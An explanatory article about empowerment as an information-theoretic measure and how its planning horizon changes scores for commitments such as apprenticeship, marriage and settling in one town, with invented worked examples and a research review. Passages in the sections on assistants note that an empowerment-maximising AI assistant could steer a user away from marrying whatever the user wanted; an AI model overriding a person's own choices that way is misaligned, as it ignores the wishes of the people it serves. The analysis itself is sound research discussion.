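# How the planning horizon of an empowerment measure changes its score for marriage, apprenticeship and settling down

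## What n-step empowerment counts, and why long commitments are a hard case

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures the options open to an agent, which is anything that acts and perceives, such as a bacterium, a robot or a person. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced it in 2005. Their paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defined it as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what the agent later observes. In a world without chance, one counts the states that the agent could bring about in a given number of steps and could tell apart, then takes the logarithm of that count. The number of steps is the horizon.

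Binding commitments are hard to score with n-step empowerment. A person who marries, enters an apprenticeship or settles in one town gives up some outcomes immediately and may gain others only years later. With a one-year horizon the score includes only the loss, while with a twenty-year horizon it may include both, so the same marriage could come out as a bad move or a good one depending on a horizon chosen for other reasons.

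### Where the idea came from

Designers of artificial agents usually write a new utility function for each task. The function gives each situation a number, and the agent prefers situations with higher numbers. Klyubin and his co-authors wanted a single function that would serve any agent in any surroundings. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, starts from quantities that living things already seem to pursue: sugar around a bacterium, social rank in a group of chimpanzees, money in a bank account. More sugar gives the bacterium time to reach more places, higher rank gives the chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money lets its owner do more things. Othello players had found something similar when they began to judge positions by mobility, the number of moves open to a player.

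Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use a more everyday example in *Empowerment*, a survey of the first years of this work. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without one. Salge and his co-authors interpret this as a preference for being prepared, and they treat preparedness as a stand-in for prospects of survival and reproduction that no animal could work out directly. The original paper's slogan was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". The condition that everything else is equal matters for commitments, because a marriage changes much besides the number of options.

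### From actions to bits

Empowerment counts the different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about, rather than the actions available to it. As Klyubin and colleagues point out, an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has no control over anything. The measure also needs a rule for which outcomes differ. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if the feeling in the hands matters too. Klyubin and colleagues count two outcomes as different if the agent can perceive the difference. *Keep Your Options Open*, a later paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), describes the measure as covering the "options available and visible to the organism".

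They turned this into a number with information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. A sender transmits a signal through a channel, where noise may alter it before it reaches the receiver. For empowerment, the agent's choice of action is the signal sent, its later observation is the signal received, and the world in between is the channel. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Singling out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, or 3 bits.

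Write A for the action and S for the state that the agent observes afterwards. The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about S before anyone knows the action, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Their difference is the mutual information:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

The mutual information between an agent's actions and what it later observes depends on how often the agent picks each action. Empowerment is the highest mutual information the agent can get by varying those frequencies, which is the capacity of the channel from actions to observations. It is zero when the agent's actions make no difference to what it observes. Death scores zero because every action has the same effect for a dead agent.

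If chance plays no part, each action has exactly one result, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). This entropy is highest when all the reachable states are equally likely, which the agent could bring about by choosing one action for each state and picking among them with equal probability. If N states are reachable, the entropy is then the sum of N terms of (1/N) × log₂ N, which is log₂ N. Eight reachable states give 3 bits and sixteen give 4. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) observe in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that empowerment in such a world is simply a measure of reachability.

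Because the score is logarithmic, halving the number of reachable outcomes always lowers it by one bit, whether the number falls from 8 to 4 or from 8,000 to 4,000. A commitment's effect on the score therefore depends on the proportion of outcomes it removes or adds. A handful of new outcomes raises the score only slightly for a person who already has thousands.

Chance lowers the score because it weakens the link between the agent's actions and what it then observes. If an agent has two actions, and each produces its intended outcome nine times in ten and the other action's outcome once in ten, the capacity is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the actions always worked. If each action produced either outcome half the time, the capacity would be zero, although both outcomes would still be possible. A marriage may lead to many different lives, but this variety raises the spouses' empowerment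 only to the extent that their own actions affect which life follows.

### Several steps, and the horizon

A single action rarely shows much about a situation, so researchers mostly use n-step empowerment. They treat a whole sequence of n actions as the signal sent, and the state that the agent observes after the last of them as the signal received:

Eₙ(s) = the maximum of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ), starting from state s, over all ways of choosing the sequence

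The usual version of n-step empowerment is open-loop, meaning that the agent chooses all n actions before it starts. In a closed-loop version, it can choose each action in response to what has happened so far. The two versions give the same value when the environment is deterministic and the agent knows the starting state, because it can then foresee everything it might respond to.

The simplest illustration in the 2005 paper is an endless square grid. An agent can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and it observes its own position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which is 5 after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that count, or about 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits.

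Only the state after the last step counts towards the n-step empowerment score. This makes no difference on the grid, where an agent that arrives early can wait in its cell until step n, but people cannot always wait like that. If someone could enjoy an outcome in the second year but could not preserve it until the tenth, it adds nothing to a ten-year score unless the description of the tenth-year state includes some lasting trace of it, such as a memory or a qualification.

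Klyubin and colleagues then placed a box on the grid and computed five-step empowerment again. An immovable box blocked some paths, and the score near it fell to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells instead of 61. When the agent could push the box and perceive where it ended up, each combination of agent position and box position counted as a separate outcome, and the score near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations. An agent that could push the box but not perceive it had 5.93 bits everywhere. Researchers call this a flat landscape, and it means the measure gives no guidance. In every version, the box had no effect on the score when the agent was more than five cells away.

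A commitment can combine the effects of the immovable box and the pushable one, because it blocks some options in the near term and may open new ones later. Which of these effects the score includes depends on n. Klyubin and colleagues describe the horizon as the measure's foresight, and note that the score jumps once the horizon is long enough to reach a feature of the world, such as an object to manipulate. Until then the feature contributes nothing. Salge and colleagues warn that a world may change drastically just beyond the horizon, and their maze maps look different at different values of n. For a human life, how far ahead the measure reaches also depends on the length of each step. Ten one-month steps end before most apprenticeships do, while ten one-year steps extend well past them.

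The 2005 paper explained the appeal of empowerment by the wish to be able to do many things "in the long term". But an agent also had to be able to compute the measure from its immediate surroundings, so the measure had to stop at n steps ahead. This limit does little harm in a uniform grid, where the next hundred cells resemble the last hundred. But the years after a wedding or the end of training may not resemble the years before at all.

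### Scoring a state and choosing what to do

Empowerment scores a state by what the agent could do from there, regardless of what the agent then does. A rich recluse who never leaves the house may therefore score very high. Salge and colleagues describe this as asking what state would be good to be in, instead of what would be good to do.

An agent needs a further rule to choose actions using empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues used a greedy rule to control a simulated cart with a pole hinged on top. At each step, the controller worked out the states that pushing the cart left or right would lead to, computed the ten-step empowerment of each, and chose the push that led to the higher score. It therefore looked one step ahead for the action and ten more for the score. The controller kept the pole up, although nobody had specified balancing as a goal, because a pole past a critical angle falls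 whatever the controller does, and that state scores zero. Some states in which the pole leaned to one side and was swinging back towards the vertical scored 0.07 bits higher than the upright position, but the controller could not reach them through its own actions.

A rule that follows the score compares marrying today with declining. The score for declining depends on everything the person can still do afterwards, which may include marrying next year, so a high score for the married state does not settle which option the rule would choose.

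### Why anyone would score a human commitment

Some researchers propose AI assistants that raise a person's empowerment without guessing the person's goals. In *AvE* (Du et al., 2020), an artificial agent cleared the person's path instead of carrying the person to a destination. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) extended the approach to a cooperative cooking game, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied it to language models that help programmers. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) has the same aim but replaces channel capacity with a measure of how well people can attain possible goals. A person who can choose among k goals and attain any of them for certain still gets log₂ k bits. If marriage lowered such a score, an assistant that tried to raise the score would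 tend to steer its user away from marrying, whatever the user wanted.

Applying these proposals to long commitments means extrapolating from grids, kitchens and code completion to much larger decisions. But the proposals are general, and they are attractive because the assistant does not need to know what the person wants. Without that knowledge, it cannot disregard a low score for marriage on the ground that this person wants to be married. Salge and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for artificial agents, since an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a low-empowerment state even if someone wants it reached.

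### The claim under test

A defender of the measure could argue that it penalizes commitment only when the horizon is short. Commitments take time to open up new options, so a short horizon includes the options lost but not those gained later. On this view, a longer horizon would include both and remove the penalty.

To test the claim one has to say what the penalty is. Let Eₙ(commit) be the n-step empowerment of a person who has just committed, and Eₙ(decline) that of the same person who has just declined. The penalty at horizon n is

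Eₙ(decline) − Eₙ(commit)

The claim is then that this penalty is positive for small n and zero or negative from some horizon onwards. A negative penalty means that the commitment scores higher, but a penalty of zero may mean only that the horizon is so long that a person can reach everything from anywhere, as happens in a small maze, so the score no longer distinguishes between the two choices.

The apprenticeship shows why the claim is plausible, though the definition of empowerment doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the apprentice cannot take other work for three years, but can then practice a trade that was closed to them before. A horizon shorter than three years includes only the options they lose. A longer horizon includes the trade, but it also gives the person who declined more time to study, move, save or find another master, so the apprentice's list of possible outcomes may not grow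 faster.

Which list grows faster depends partly on the exit rules. If a person can leave a commitment tomorrow without losing anything, they can reach nearly every outcome an uncommitted person can, just one step later. The penalty can then shrink almost to nothing as the horizon lengthens, even though the commitment has added no new outcomes. If leaving is impossible, the lost outcomes stay lost at every horizon, and only new ones can make up for them.

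Whether the offer stays open matters just as much. Someone who can accept the same apprenticeship next year can still learn the trade, provided the horizon is long enough for a late start. The outcomes that the commitment leads to then count whether the person commits now or waits, so committing now can hardly score higher than waiting at any horizon. If the offer is made only once, declining it rules out those outcomes permanently.

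The score also depends on how later behaviour is modelled. Channel capacity is a maximum over everything a person could do, so a devoted spouse who could leave but never would still gets full credit for every life that leaving would make possible. The score would change if the model used how people tend to act instead. It would also change under different assumptions about how a husband, wife, employer or landlord responds, because their responses determine which plans succeed.

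Finally, the score depends entirely on how the modeller describes the world. An apprenticeship will score well at long horizons if the modeller assumes it leads to a dozen occupations, but probably poorly if the modeller assumes it leads to only one. Choosing a different n can't replace empirical evidence about which options marriage, apprenticeship and long residence in one place actually open up.

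## Describing a commitment and scoring it at each horizon: a worked example

To score a commitment, a modeller first describes it as a set of situations and the moves a person can make between them. The modeller must specify which outcomes the commitment removes, which it adds, and two durations. The lock-in period is the time after committing during which leaving is impossible or carries a penalty. The pay-off time is the time from committing until new outcomes come within reach. The modeller also needs an exit rule, which sets out when the person may leave, the penalty for leaving and the situation they end up in afterwards.

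A commitment's lock-in period often differs from the time it takes to bring benefits. An apprentice joiner whose contract ends after three years may need another three to find customers, while a couple may benefit within months from a marriage that would take years to undo. Both durations must be in the same unit as the horizon. If one step is a year, a six-month notice period has to be rounded to zero or to a full year.

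The modeller then takes each horizon n in turn and lists the situations that the person could be in after exactly n steps, once for declining and once for committing. Let D be the number on the list for declining. Let R be the number of those situations that the committed person cannot be in at step n, and G the number that only the committed person can be in. In a world without chance, the penalty at that horizon is

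log₂ D − log₂ (D − R + G)

This is positive exactly when R is larger than G. All three numbers can change with n, so the modeller has to repeat the count at each horizon.

### Which differences count as different states

The counts depend on which situations the modeller treats as different. In the box experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, the score near the box rose only when the agent could both push the box and perceive it. Perceiving a box it could not move made no difference. Salge and colleagues point out that perceiving the pushable box let the agent tell apart states its pushing had produced all along, without increasing the number of states it could produce.

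Like the box, an apprentice's skill and a couple's trust add to the count only if the state description includes them and the person's own actions affect them. If a state consists only of an address and a job, someone who has spent three years learning to make cabinets may end up in the same state as someone who has spent three years sweeping the workshop. If trust between spouses deepened at the same rate however they behaved, only one level of trust would be possible after ten years, so recording it would add nothing to the count, as with the immovable box.

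A skill can raise the score even if it isn't counted as an outcome. In a simulated world of blocks, Salge and colleagues compared outcomes only by the agent's location. The agent still picked up a block of earth and used it to bridge a stream of lava that divided the world. Holding the block increased the number of places it could reach within 15 steps. The starting state has to include the block, or the skill, because what the agent can do next depends on it. The list of outcomes can leave it out, and the skill then counts only through the places or jobs it opens by step n.

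*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows a similar effect in a well-known taxi problem. A taxi drives around a grid of 25 cells, picks up a passenger at one of four marked places and delivers them to another. The state includes the taxi's position and the passenger's location and destination, which makes 500 states. Three-step empowerment was higher where a passenger was waiting and in cells up to two steps away. From two steps away, the taxi can reach the passenger in two moves and pick them up with the third. If the state had included only the taxi's position, being able to pick up the passenger would not have raised the score.

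Skill can also make actions more reliable. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, increased an agent's skill in a very small simulated world, and its median empowerment rose from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. The model is too simple to estimate what training does for a real apprentice, but it shows that the measure responds to skill when the model lets skill change what actions achieve.

Knowledge can have the same effect if the model represents what the agent knows. In an example from *Active Inference* (2026), an agent can go left or right, with cheese on one side and a shock on the other, or look at a cue first. Before it sees the cue, going left and going right count as one outcome because the agent cannot tell which is which, and its score is 1 bit. Afterwards it can distinguish three outcomes, and its score is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A first year in a workshop might help an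 apprentice in this way, by showing which branches of the trade differ in ways that matter to them.

### An apprenticeship offered once

This invented example uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A cabinetmaker offers someone a three-year apprenticeship. If they decline, they can never take it up later. Each time step is one year.

The person who declines can live in any of four towns and do either of two kinds of unskilled work. That makes 8 ordinary situations, and the person can move between any two of them within a year, so they score 3 bits at every horizon.

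The person who signs has no choice for the first three one-year steps. They live with the master, do the work the master gives them, and cannot leave. Only one situation is possible after each of those steps, so the score is 0 bits at n = 1, 2 and 3. At step 4 they can enter any of 32 situations, each combining one of the same four towns with one of eight kinds of work (the two unskilled kinds and six in the trade). They can move freely among these afterwards, so the score is 5 bits from n = 4 onwards.

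Each situation's description includes the town, the work and whether the person is qualified, so a qualified cabinetmaker who sweeps floors is in a different state from an unqualified sweeper. Signing removes all 8 ordinary situations and eventually adds 32 others.

The penalty is 3 bits at horizons of one to three years. From four years onwards it is −2 bits, so signing scores higher. The claim under test holds in this example, because the measure penalises the commitment only at short horizons.

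A score of zero, the same as a dead agent's, is too low for the training years because the description ignores how the apprentice spends the evenings, whom they befriend and how carefully they work. If the description included a free choice among four evening pursuits, the apprentice would score 2 bits during training.

Tsiokos gives a small demonstration of the opposite mistake, which is to treat an outside timetable as the agent's own choice. A system with only one available action scores 0 bits at every horizon, but this mistake produced a false score of 1 bit. If the master moves the apprentice between two workshops on a fixed rota, the apprentice ends up in different places, but not because of their own actions.

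### Changing one assumption at a time

The table compares the original contract with variations in the exit rule and in what the qualification opens.

| Choice | Situations, n = 1 to 3 | Bits | Situations, n = 4 onwards | Bits | Penalty, n = 1 to 3 | Penalty, n = 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 8 | 3.00 | 8 | 3.00 | – | – |
| Sign, no quitting, 32 situations open later | 1 | 0.00 | 32 | 5.00 | 3.00 | −2.00 |
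| Sign, free quitting, 32 open later | 9 | 3.17 | 40 | 5.32 | −0.17 | −2.32 |
| Sign, quitting leaves 4 of the 8, 32 open later | 5 | 2.32 | 36 | 5.17 | 0.68 | −2.17 |
| Sign, no quitting, 6 open later | 1 | 0.00 | 6 | 2.58 | 3.00 | 0.42 |
| Sign, free quitting, 6 open later | 9 | 3.17 | 14 | 3.81 | −0.17 | −0.81 |

Suppose first that the apprentice may quit at any step and go straight to any of the 8 ordinary situations. During training, the apprentice can reach 9 situations: the 8 ordinary ones and still being an apprentice. From step 4, 40 situations are reachable, because the apprentice could have quit earlier or qualified. The penalty disappears at every horizon, including one year, although the training takes as long as before and its benefits come no sooner.

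A commitment can lower empowerment only if there is some barrier to leaving. This follows from the definition and does not depend on the numbers. Someone who can quit at once and be in any situation that declining would have led to can follow every plan open to a person who declined, plus others. Empowerment is a maximum over plans, and adding plans cannot lower a maximum.

Salge and colleagues simulated a similar choice in a block world. They placed different agents on a small patch of ground and let each act to raise its estimated 15-step empowerment. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down, then used the earth to build staircases. An agent that could not climb usually stayed on the surface, because digging was irreversible for an agent that could never climb out of a hole. Both agents used the same horizon and decision rule. Irreversibility may not explain the whole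 difference, since the climbing agent could also use blocks to get higher.

Exit rules in real contracts are seldom so simple, and returning may depend on luck. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reversible action. An action is strongly reversible if, whatever its result, some plan is guaranteed to lead back to the original state. It is weakly reversible if a plan might lead back, without guaranteeing it. Signing a contract with a cooling-off period is close to strongly reversible. Giving up a job that the old employer might not offer again is only weakly reversible. The free-quitting example assumes that return is certain, and any doubt about it would lower the score.

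Whether a person can return depends on how the states are described. If the description includes having once been an apprentice, nobody who quits can get back to any of the original 8 situations. The score would still be 3.17 bits, even if employers think worse of people who quit, because 8 situations as a former apprentice would replace the original ones.

Some barriers only delay leaving. Suppose quitting requires a year's notice, during which the apprentice can do nothing else. After one step they are either still training or serving notice, which gives 1 bit and a penalty of 2 bits. After two steps they could be in any of the 8 ordinary situations, or serving notice, or still training. Those 10 situations give 3.32 bits, so there is no longer a penalty.

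Other barriers do lasting damage. If a debt to the master leaves anyone who quits with only 4 of the 8 ordinary situations, both immediately and later, the penalty during training is 0.68 bits. Costs can also affect people differently. When actions have prices, Tsiokos counts only the action sequences the agent can afford from its initial budget. If quitting cost 10 units, an apprentice with savings of 12 would score 3.17 bits in the first year, while one with savings of 8 would score zero under the same contract. Tsiokos notes that the rule can give the wrong result when the budget grows along the way, as it would for an apprentice who saved part of their wages.

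Now suppose that the original ban on quitting applies but qualifying opens only 6 situations, perhaps because the contract obliges the worker to stay in the master's town for good, in one of six posts. From step 4, the score is 2.58 bits, 0.42 bits below the score for declining, however long the horizon. A commitment that opens few situations is penalised only if it also rules out the old ones. If the apprentice were free to quit, the 6 new situations would be added to the original 8, and there would be no penalty.

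The benefit may also come some time after the lock-in ends. Suppose the lock-in ends at step 4 but the apprentice cannot find work in the trade until step 7. If they can return to the 8 ordinary situations in the meantime, the penalty falls to zero at n = 4. If those situations stay closed until step 7, the apprentice still has no choice, and the penalty stays at 3 bits up to n = 6.

The risk of failure also affects the score. Suppose that each apprentice passes the final examination with probability q and enters the situation they intended, while those who fail must take a single job that they did not choose, whatever they had planned. The channel's capacity is then 5q bits. At q = 0.6 this equals the 3 bits for declining, so if fewer than six in ten apprentices qualified, the penalty would be permanent even though success still led to 32 situations. In more complicated models with chance,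 the modeller can find the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with some probability for every plan and repeatedly gives more weight to plans whose results stand out from the average, until the mutual information stops rising.

All these variations assume that the person who declines always has 8 situations. If savings and evening classes raised that number to 40 by the tenth year, the original contract would again carry a penalty, of 0.32 bits, from n = 10. So a penalty can disappear at one horizon and return at a longer one.

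Barriers to leaving cause the penalty. If the barrier lifts, a longer horizon removes the penalty only if it extends far enough for the lost outcomes to come back. If the barrier stays, the horizon has to extend past the point where the commitment opens up new outcomes, and by then there must be at least as many new outcomes as there are outcomes still lost.

### Counting whole paths, or details that do not matter

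The apprentice catches up at step 4 because n-step empowerment counts only the situation after the last step, so the three years of training no longer lower the apprentice's score once they are over. The result changes if each whole path counts as a separate outcome, as in the version of empowerment used in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026).

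The person who declines chooses among 8 situations every year, which gives 8ⁿ paths, or 3n bits. Under the original contract, the apprentice has only one path for three years and then chooses among 32 situations each year. From n = 4, signing scores 5(n − 3) bits. At n = 7 the scores are 21 bits for declining and 20 for signing, and at n = 8 they are 24 and 25. Counting paths therefore moves the end of the penalty from the fourth year to the eighth. Counting paths might suit someone who thinks that three years without choices are a loss in themselves.

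Some facts about a person's life, such as having been married for ten years without a separation, concern a path rather than a single moment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a condition on the path becomes a condition on the state once the state includes the history that led to it. A modeller can therefore keep the ordinary end-of-horizon count and add to the state only the history that matters, such as the number of years a couple have been together.

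Adding too much history to the description makes the score useless. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that remembers every action it has taken. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so empowerment is the same everywhere. The same can happen with the apprenticeship. Suppose the apprentice and the person who declined can both try each year to enter any of the 8 ordinary situations, but the apprentice's attempts always fail. If the description includes failed attempts, both people score 3 bits after one year and 9 bits after three, so the apprentice's score is no longer penalized even though the apprentice still cannot leave.

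Irrelevant details can also distort the comparison. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which a robot gives a person either a board of seven switches or the ability to attain whichever of four possible goals they have. None of the switches matters to any of these goals, but over three steps the board scores 9 bits and the useful help only 3.70, so an assistant that maximised this score would offer the board.

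An irrelevant detail does less harm if the person can vary it whichever choice they make. Suppose the description of the apprenticeship includes the colour of the person's front door, which can be any of eight. If everyone has a door to paint, every score rises by 3 bits and the penalties stay the same. But if the apprentice lodges with the master and has no door to paint, the penalty during training rises from 3 bits to 6. Before adding a detail, a modeller should therefore check whether the person could vary it equally well after committing and after declining.

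### Marriage and settling down

The same quantities describe other commitments. The numbers below are also made up for illustration and are not estimates of what divorce or moving costs.

Typically, a marriage takes time and money to leave, and its benefit grows with trust. Suppose that an unmarried person has the usual 8 situations and that a married person can choose among only 4, the places and jobs that suit both spouses. A divorce takes two years, during which nothing else is possible, and leaves enough money for only 2 of the 8 ordinary situations from then on. After five years, the couple trust each other enough to take risks they could not take before, such as starting a business together, which opens 12 further situations at step 6.

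After one or two steps, the married person can be in any of the 4 married situations or in the middle of a divorce, which gives 2.32 bits and a penalty of 0.68 bits. From step 3, they could also have completed a divorce, which raises the total to 7 situations and reduces the penalty to 0.19 bits. At step 6, they can be in any of 19 situations, which gives 4.25 bits, so marriage scores 1.25 bits higher.

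The penalty is much smaller than the apprentice's because marriage leaves the person with some choice from the start. The penalty ends only because of what trust makes possible. If the modeller left out trust and everything that depends on it, the count would stay at 7 and the penalty of 0.19 bits would be permanent. If trust instead opened no new situations, but from the sixth year the description distinguished between high and low trust, depending on how the person had behaved, each of the 4 married situations would count twice. That would give 11 situations and 3.46 bits, and the penalty would again disappear.

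Settling in one town differs from marriage because leaving is easy at first and becomes harder. Suppose that someone who settles can leave for any of the 8 ordinary situations during the first three years. After that, because of a house, a child's school and ageing parents nearby, someone who leaves can reach only 2 of the 8, either then or later. From the fourth year, being known in the town also opens 4 local situations.

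This commitment has no penalty at any horizon if a modeller scores it on the day the person arrives. Up to n = 3, the person can reach 9 situations, the same number as the apprentice who could quit freely. From n = 4, the person can reach 12, the 4 local ones and 8 others that require leaving early, which gives a score of 3.58 bits. Leaving becomes harder later, but this doesn't affect the score because every long plan that ends elsewhere can include an early departure.

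After three years in the town, the person can reach only the 4 local situations and 2 of the ordinary ones. That gives 2.58 bits, compared with 3 for someone who had never settled, and the penalty of 0.42 bits remains at every horizon. The modeller can find this penalty only by repeating the calculation as the years pass, not by lengthening the horizon on the first day. If settling elsewhere were not an option, an assistant that always chose the next step leading to the higher score would recommend settling in the town, staying for two years, and leaving in the third.

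## Choosing a fixed horizon: what researchers have done and what happened

In the worked example, the apprenticeship scored worse than declining at a horizon of three years and better at four. The marriage made the same switch at six. Anyone using the measure to advise a person has to choose one horizon, but the definition of n-step empowerment does not specify n. Researchers have mostly picked it by trial and error, within the limits of what they could compute.

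### One maze at 1, 5 and 100 steps

Salge and colleagues compare maps of one maze at several horizons. Klyubin and colleagues introduced the maze in 2005, and it has 10 by 10 cells. The agent moves and perceives as it did on the open grid, except that walls block some moves.

At n = 1, the score depends only on the walls right next to the agent. The agent can end up in at most five cells, so only five different scores are possible. An agent in the middle of a closed room three cells wide scores the same as one in an open field.

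At n = 5, the scores run from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable cells, with more central cells scoring higher. Klyubin and colleagues found that a cell with a high 5-step score also tended to have a short average distance to every other cell in the maze. A short calculation thus gave information about the whole maze, which made short horizons look safer. But Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows in general when this holds. It probably requires a world that is much the same throughout, unlike a working life interrupted by three years of training.

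At n = 100, the agent can reach every cell from any other, so every cell has the same score, log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who know everything and can do anything have no reason to prefer one situation to another. In their analogy, the gods of the Trojan War had to act through figures with limited knowledge and power before their actions had any structure. Salge and colleagues conclude that empowerment can guide an agent only if the agent's abilities are limited, and they leave open how limited those abilities should be.

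A modeller who finds that a longer horizon removes the penalty on marriage should check that the score still differs between, for example, having savings and having none.

Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, uses "blindness" for a horizon too short for the agent to reach the features that distinguish two states, and "boredom" for one so long that the agent can reach everything from both. He found both problems in one artificial network of 400,000 nodes, in which a few nodes had very many links and most had few. Two-step scores did not distinguish between the remote nodes and seven-step scores did not distinguish between the best-connected ones, so no single horizon suited the whole network.

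Seven steps is very few for a network of that size, so the horizon at which scores become equal evidently depends more on how well connected the states are than on how many there are. People may also differ in how easily they can move between states. Someone with money, contacts and a widely recognised degree might be able to reach most occupations within a few years, while someone without them could not. A ten-year horizon could then be too long to tell the first person's choices apart and too short to include the benefits of an apprenticeship for the second.

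Even when two scores differ, a slightly longer horizon may reverse their order. A fixed horizon can also give the same score to situations with different futures. Anthony describes two starting states that get the same score because an agent can reach the same number of states from each in three steps. After those steps, an agent that started in the first has no further moves, while one that started in the second can reach states with even more options. Similarly, an apprentice who cannot quit gets the same three-year score as a prisoner serving a life sentence, and their scores differ only over a longer horizon.

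### Setting the horizon by trial and error

Jung and colleagues computed empowerment for three simulated machines: a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one swing, a bicycle that falls over unless its rider steers and leans, and a two-part robot that hangs from a bar like a gymnast. For each, they looked informally for the shortest horizon that gave the desired effect. Three steps were enough to balance the pendulum and the bicycle, and the robot needed five to do a handstand. The controller using the three-step score swung the pendulum up almost as directly as one they had optimised for that task.

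Besides the number of steps, Jung and colleagues had to choose how much noise to add to the simulated movements. Without noise, nearly every sequence of actions would have led to a different result, and every state would have scored close to the maximum. Too much noise made the results of different actions hard to tell apart. The right amount depended on the horizon and the length of a step, and they knew of no way to find a good combination except by trial and error.

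Researchers could adjust the horizon until it worked because they knew what counted as success, such as an upright pendulum. Nobody can say in advance whether a given person ought to marry, so if a modeller lengthens the horizon until the score favours marriage, the result reflects the modeller's own opinion of marriage.

Anthony suggests a rule that requires no target. The agent starts with the lowest possible n and raises it only if it cannot yet detect any differences in what it can do. This rule would be biased against commitments, because the search would usually end before n was large enough to include their benefits. In the apprenticeship example, signing and declining already differ at n = 1, so the search would end there, with the full penalty for signing.

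Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, judged horizons by how much they helped an agent learn. They first mapped empowerment across a small gridworld at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps. The 32-step map was almost uniform, because the agent could reach most cells from anywhere within 32 steps. They then trained agents in two stages. In the first stage, an agent had no task and was rewarded for moving to cells with high empowerment. In the second, the researchers measured how quickly it learned to reach a particular goal cell. They repeated the second stage for every possible goal, which took 835 training runs for each of the algorithms they tested in this way.

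Schneider and colleagues compared horizons using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards by trial and error. Agents first trained on empowerment learned to reach their goals faster than agents without this training. The advantage shrank as the horizon became shorter, and performance also fell when the horizon was too long. They infer that the best horizon depends on the environment.

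This is a better test than tuning n until a pendulum balances, because it measures whether a high score prepares an agent for many different goals. However, the clear benefit came from one algorithm in one small gridworld, and practising on empowerment gave no clear benefit with PPO, a more advanced algorithm. The agent could also undo any move by stepping back, so the gridworld had nothing like a lock-in period. The experiment supports the idea that a horizon can be too short or too long, but it doesn't indicate how many years would be right for a person.

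### The cost of long horizons, and shortcuts

Long horizons also take a lot of computation. With five possible actions at each step, there are 5ⁿ possible sequences of n steps, which is 3,125 for five steps and about 9.8 million for ten. A three-year apprenticeship with five choices each month would have more than 10²⁵ possible sequences.

If chance plays no part, a modeller can avoid most of this work by listing the reachable states after each step and dropping duplicates. The list for the maze never has more than 100 entries. If chance does play a part, two sequences may lead to the same states with different probabilities, so the modeller cannot simply merge them. In the method Jung and colleagues used, the work grows with the square of the number of sequences.

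They kept that number down by making each action last longer. The bicycle's controls stayed fixed for four simulation steps at a time, so three actions covered twelve steps. The equivalent for a human life is to let one step stand for several years. With five-year steps, a ten-year horizon takes only two steps, but nobody in the model can change their action during a step. The model would treat an apprentice who was free to leave after one year as bound for five. Because the penalty comes from barriers to leaving, long steps can create a penalty that the real contract would not have.

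Anthony and his colleagues proposed another shortcut, called impoverished empowerment. As Salge and colleagues explain it, the method examines every sequence of a manageable length and keeps only the few that contribute most to the score at the starting state. It then extends each of these by the same number of steps and selects again. If it kept ten of the 3,125 five-step sequences, it would examine 31,250 extensions to reach ten steps, instead of 9.8 million complete sequences. According to Jung and colleagues, such pruning can lengthen the horizon more than tenfold for about the same effort.

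Pruning can remove slow, narrow paths before they open up more options, and many commitments are like this. In the version of the apprenticeship that the apprentice may quit at any time, suppose the method looks one year ahead in each round and keeps four outcomes from each starting point. After the first year the apprentice can be in any of nine situations, only one of which is still being in training. Any four of the nine give a score of 2 bits, so the score does not favour keeping the training. If the method breaks ties at random, the training survives one round with probability 4/9 and all three rounds with probability about 9 per cent. In the other 91 per cent of cases, the 32 situations open to a qualified cabinetmaker are never counted.

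If each round covers four years instead, the apprentice can reach 40 situations by the end of the first round, and 32 of them require the qualification. Four picked at random would include at least one of those 32 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Pruning therefore does little harm to a commitment whose benefits arrive within one round, but it can easily discard one whose benefits take several rounds to arrive.

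A little noise changes which sequences the method keeps. Salge and colleagues point out that noise makes neighbouring end states overlap, so the method tends to select sequences that end far apart. It could therefore keep the apprenticeship, since being in training is unlike any of the ordinary situations, but drop one of two commitments that begin alike. A first year with a cabinetmaker may resemble one with a boatbuilder so closely that the method keeps only one, although they lead to different trades.

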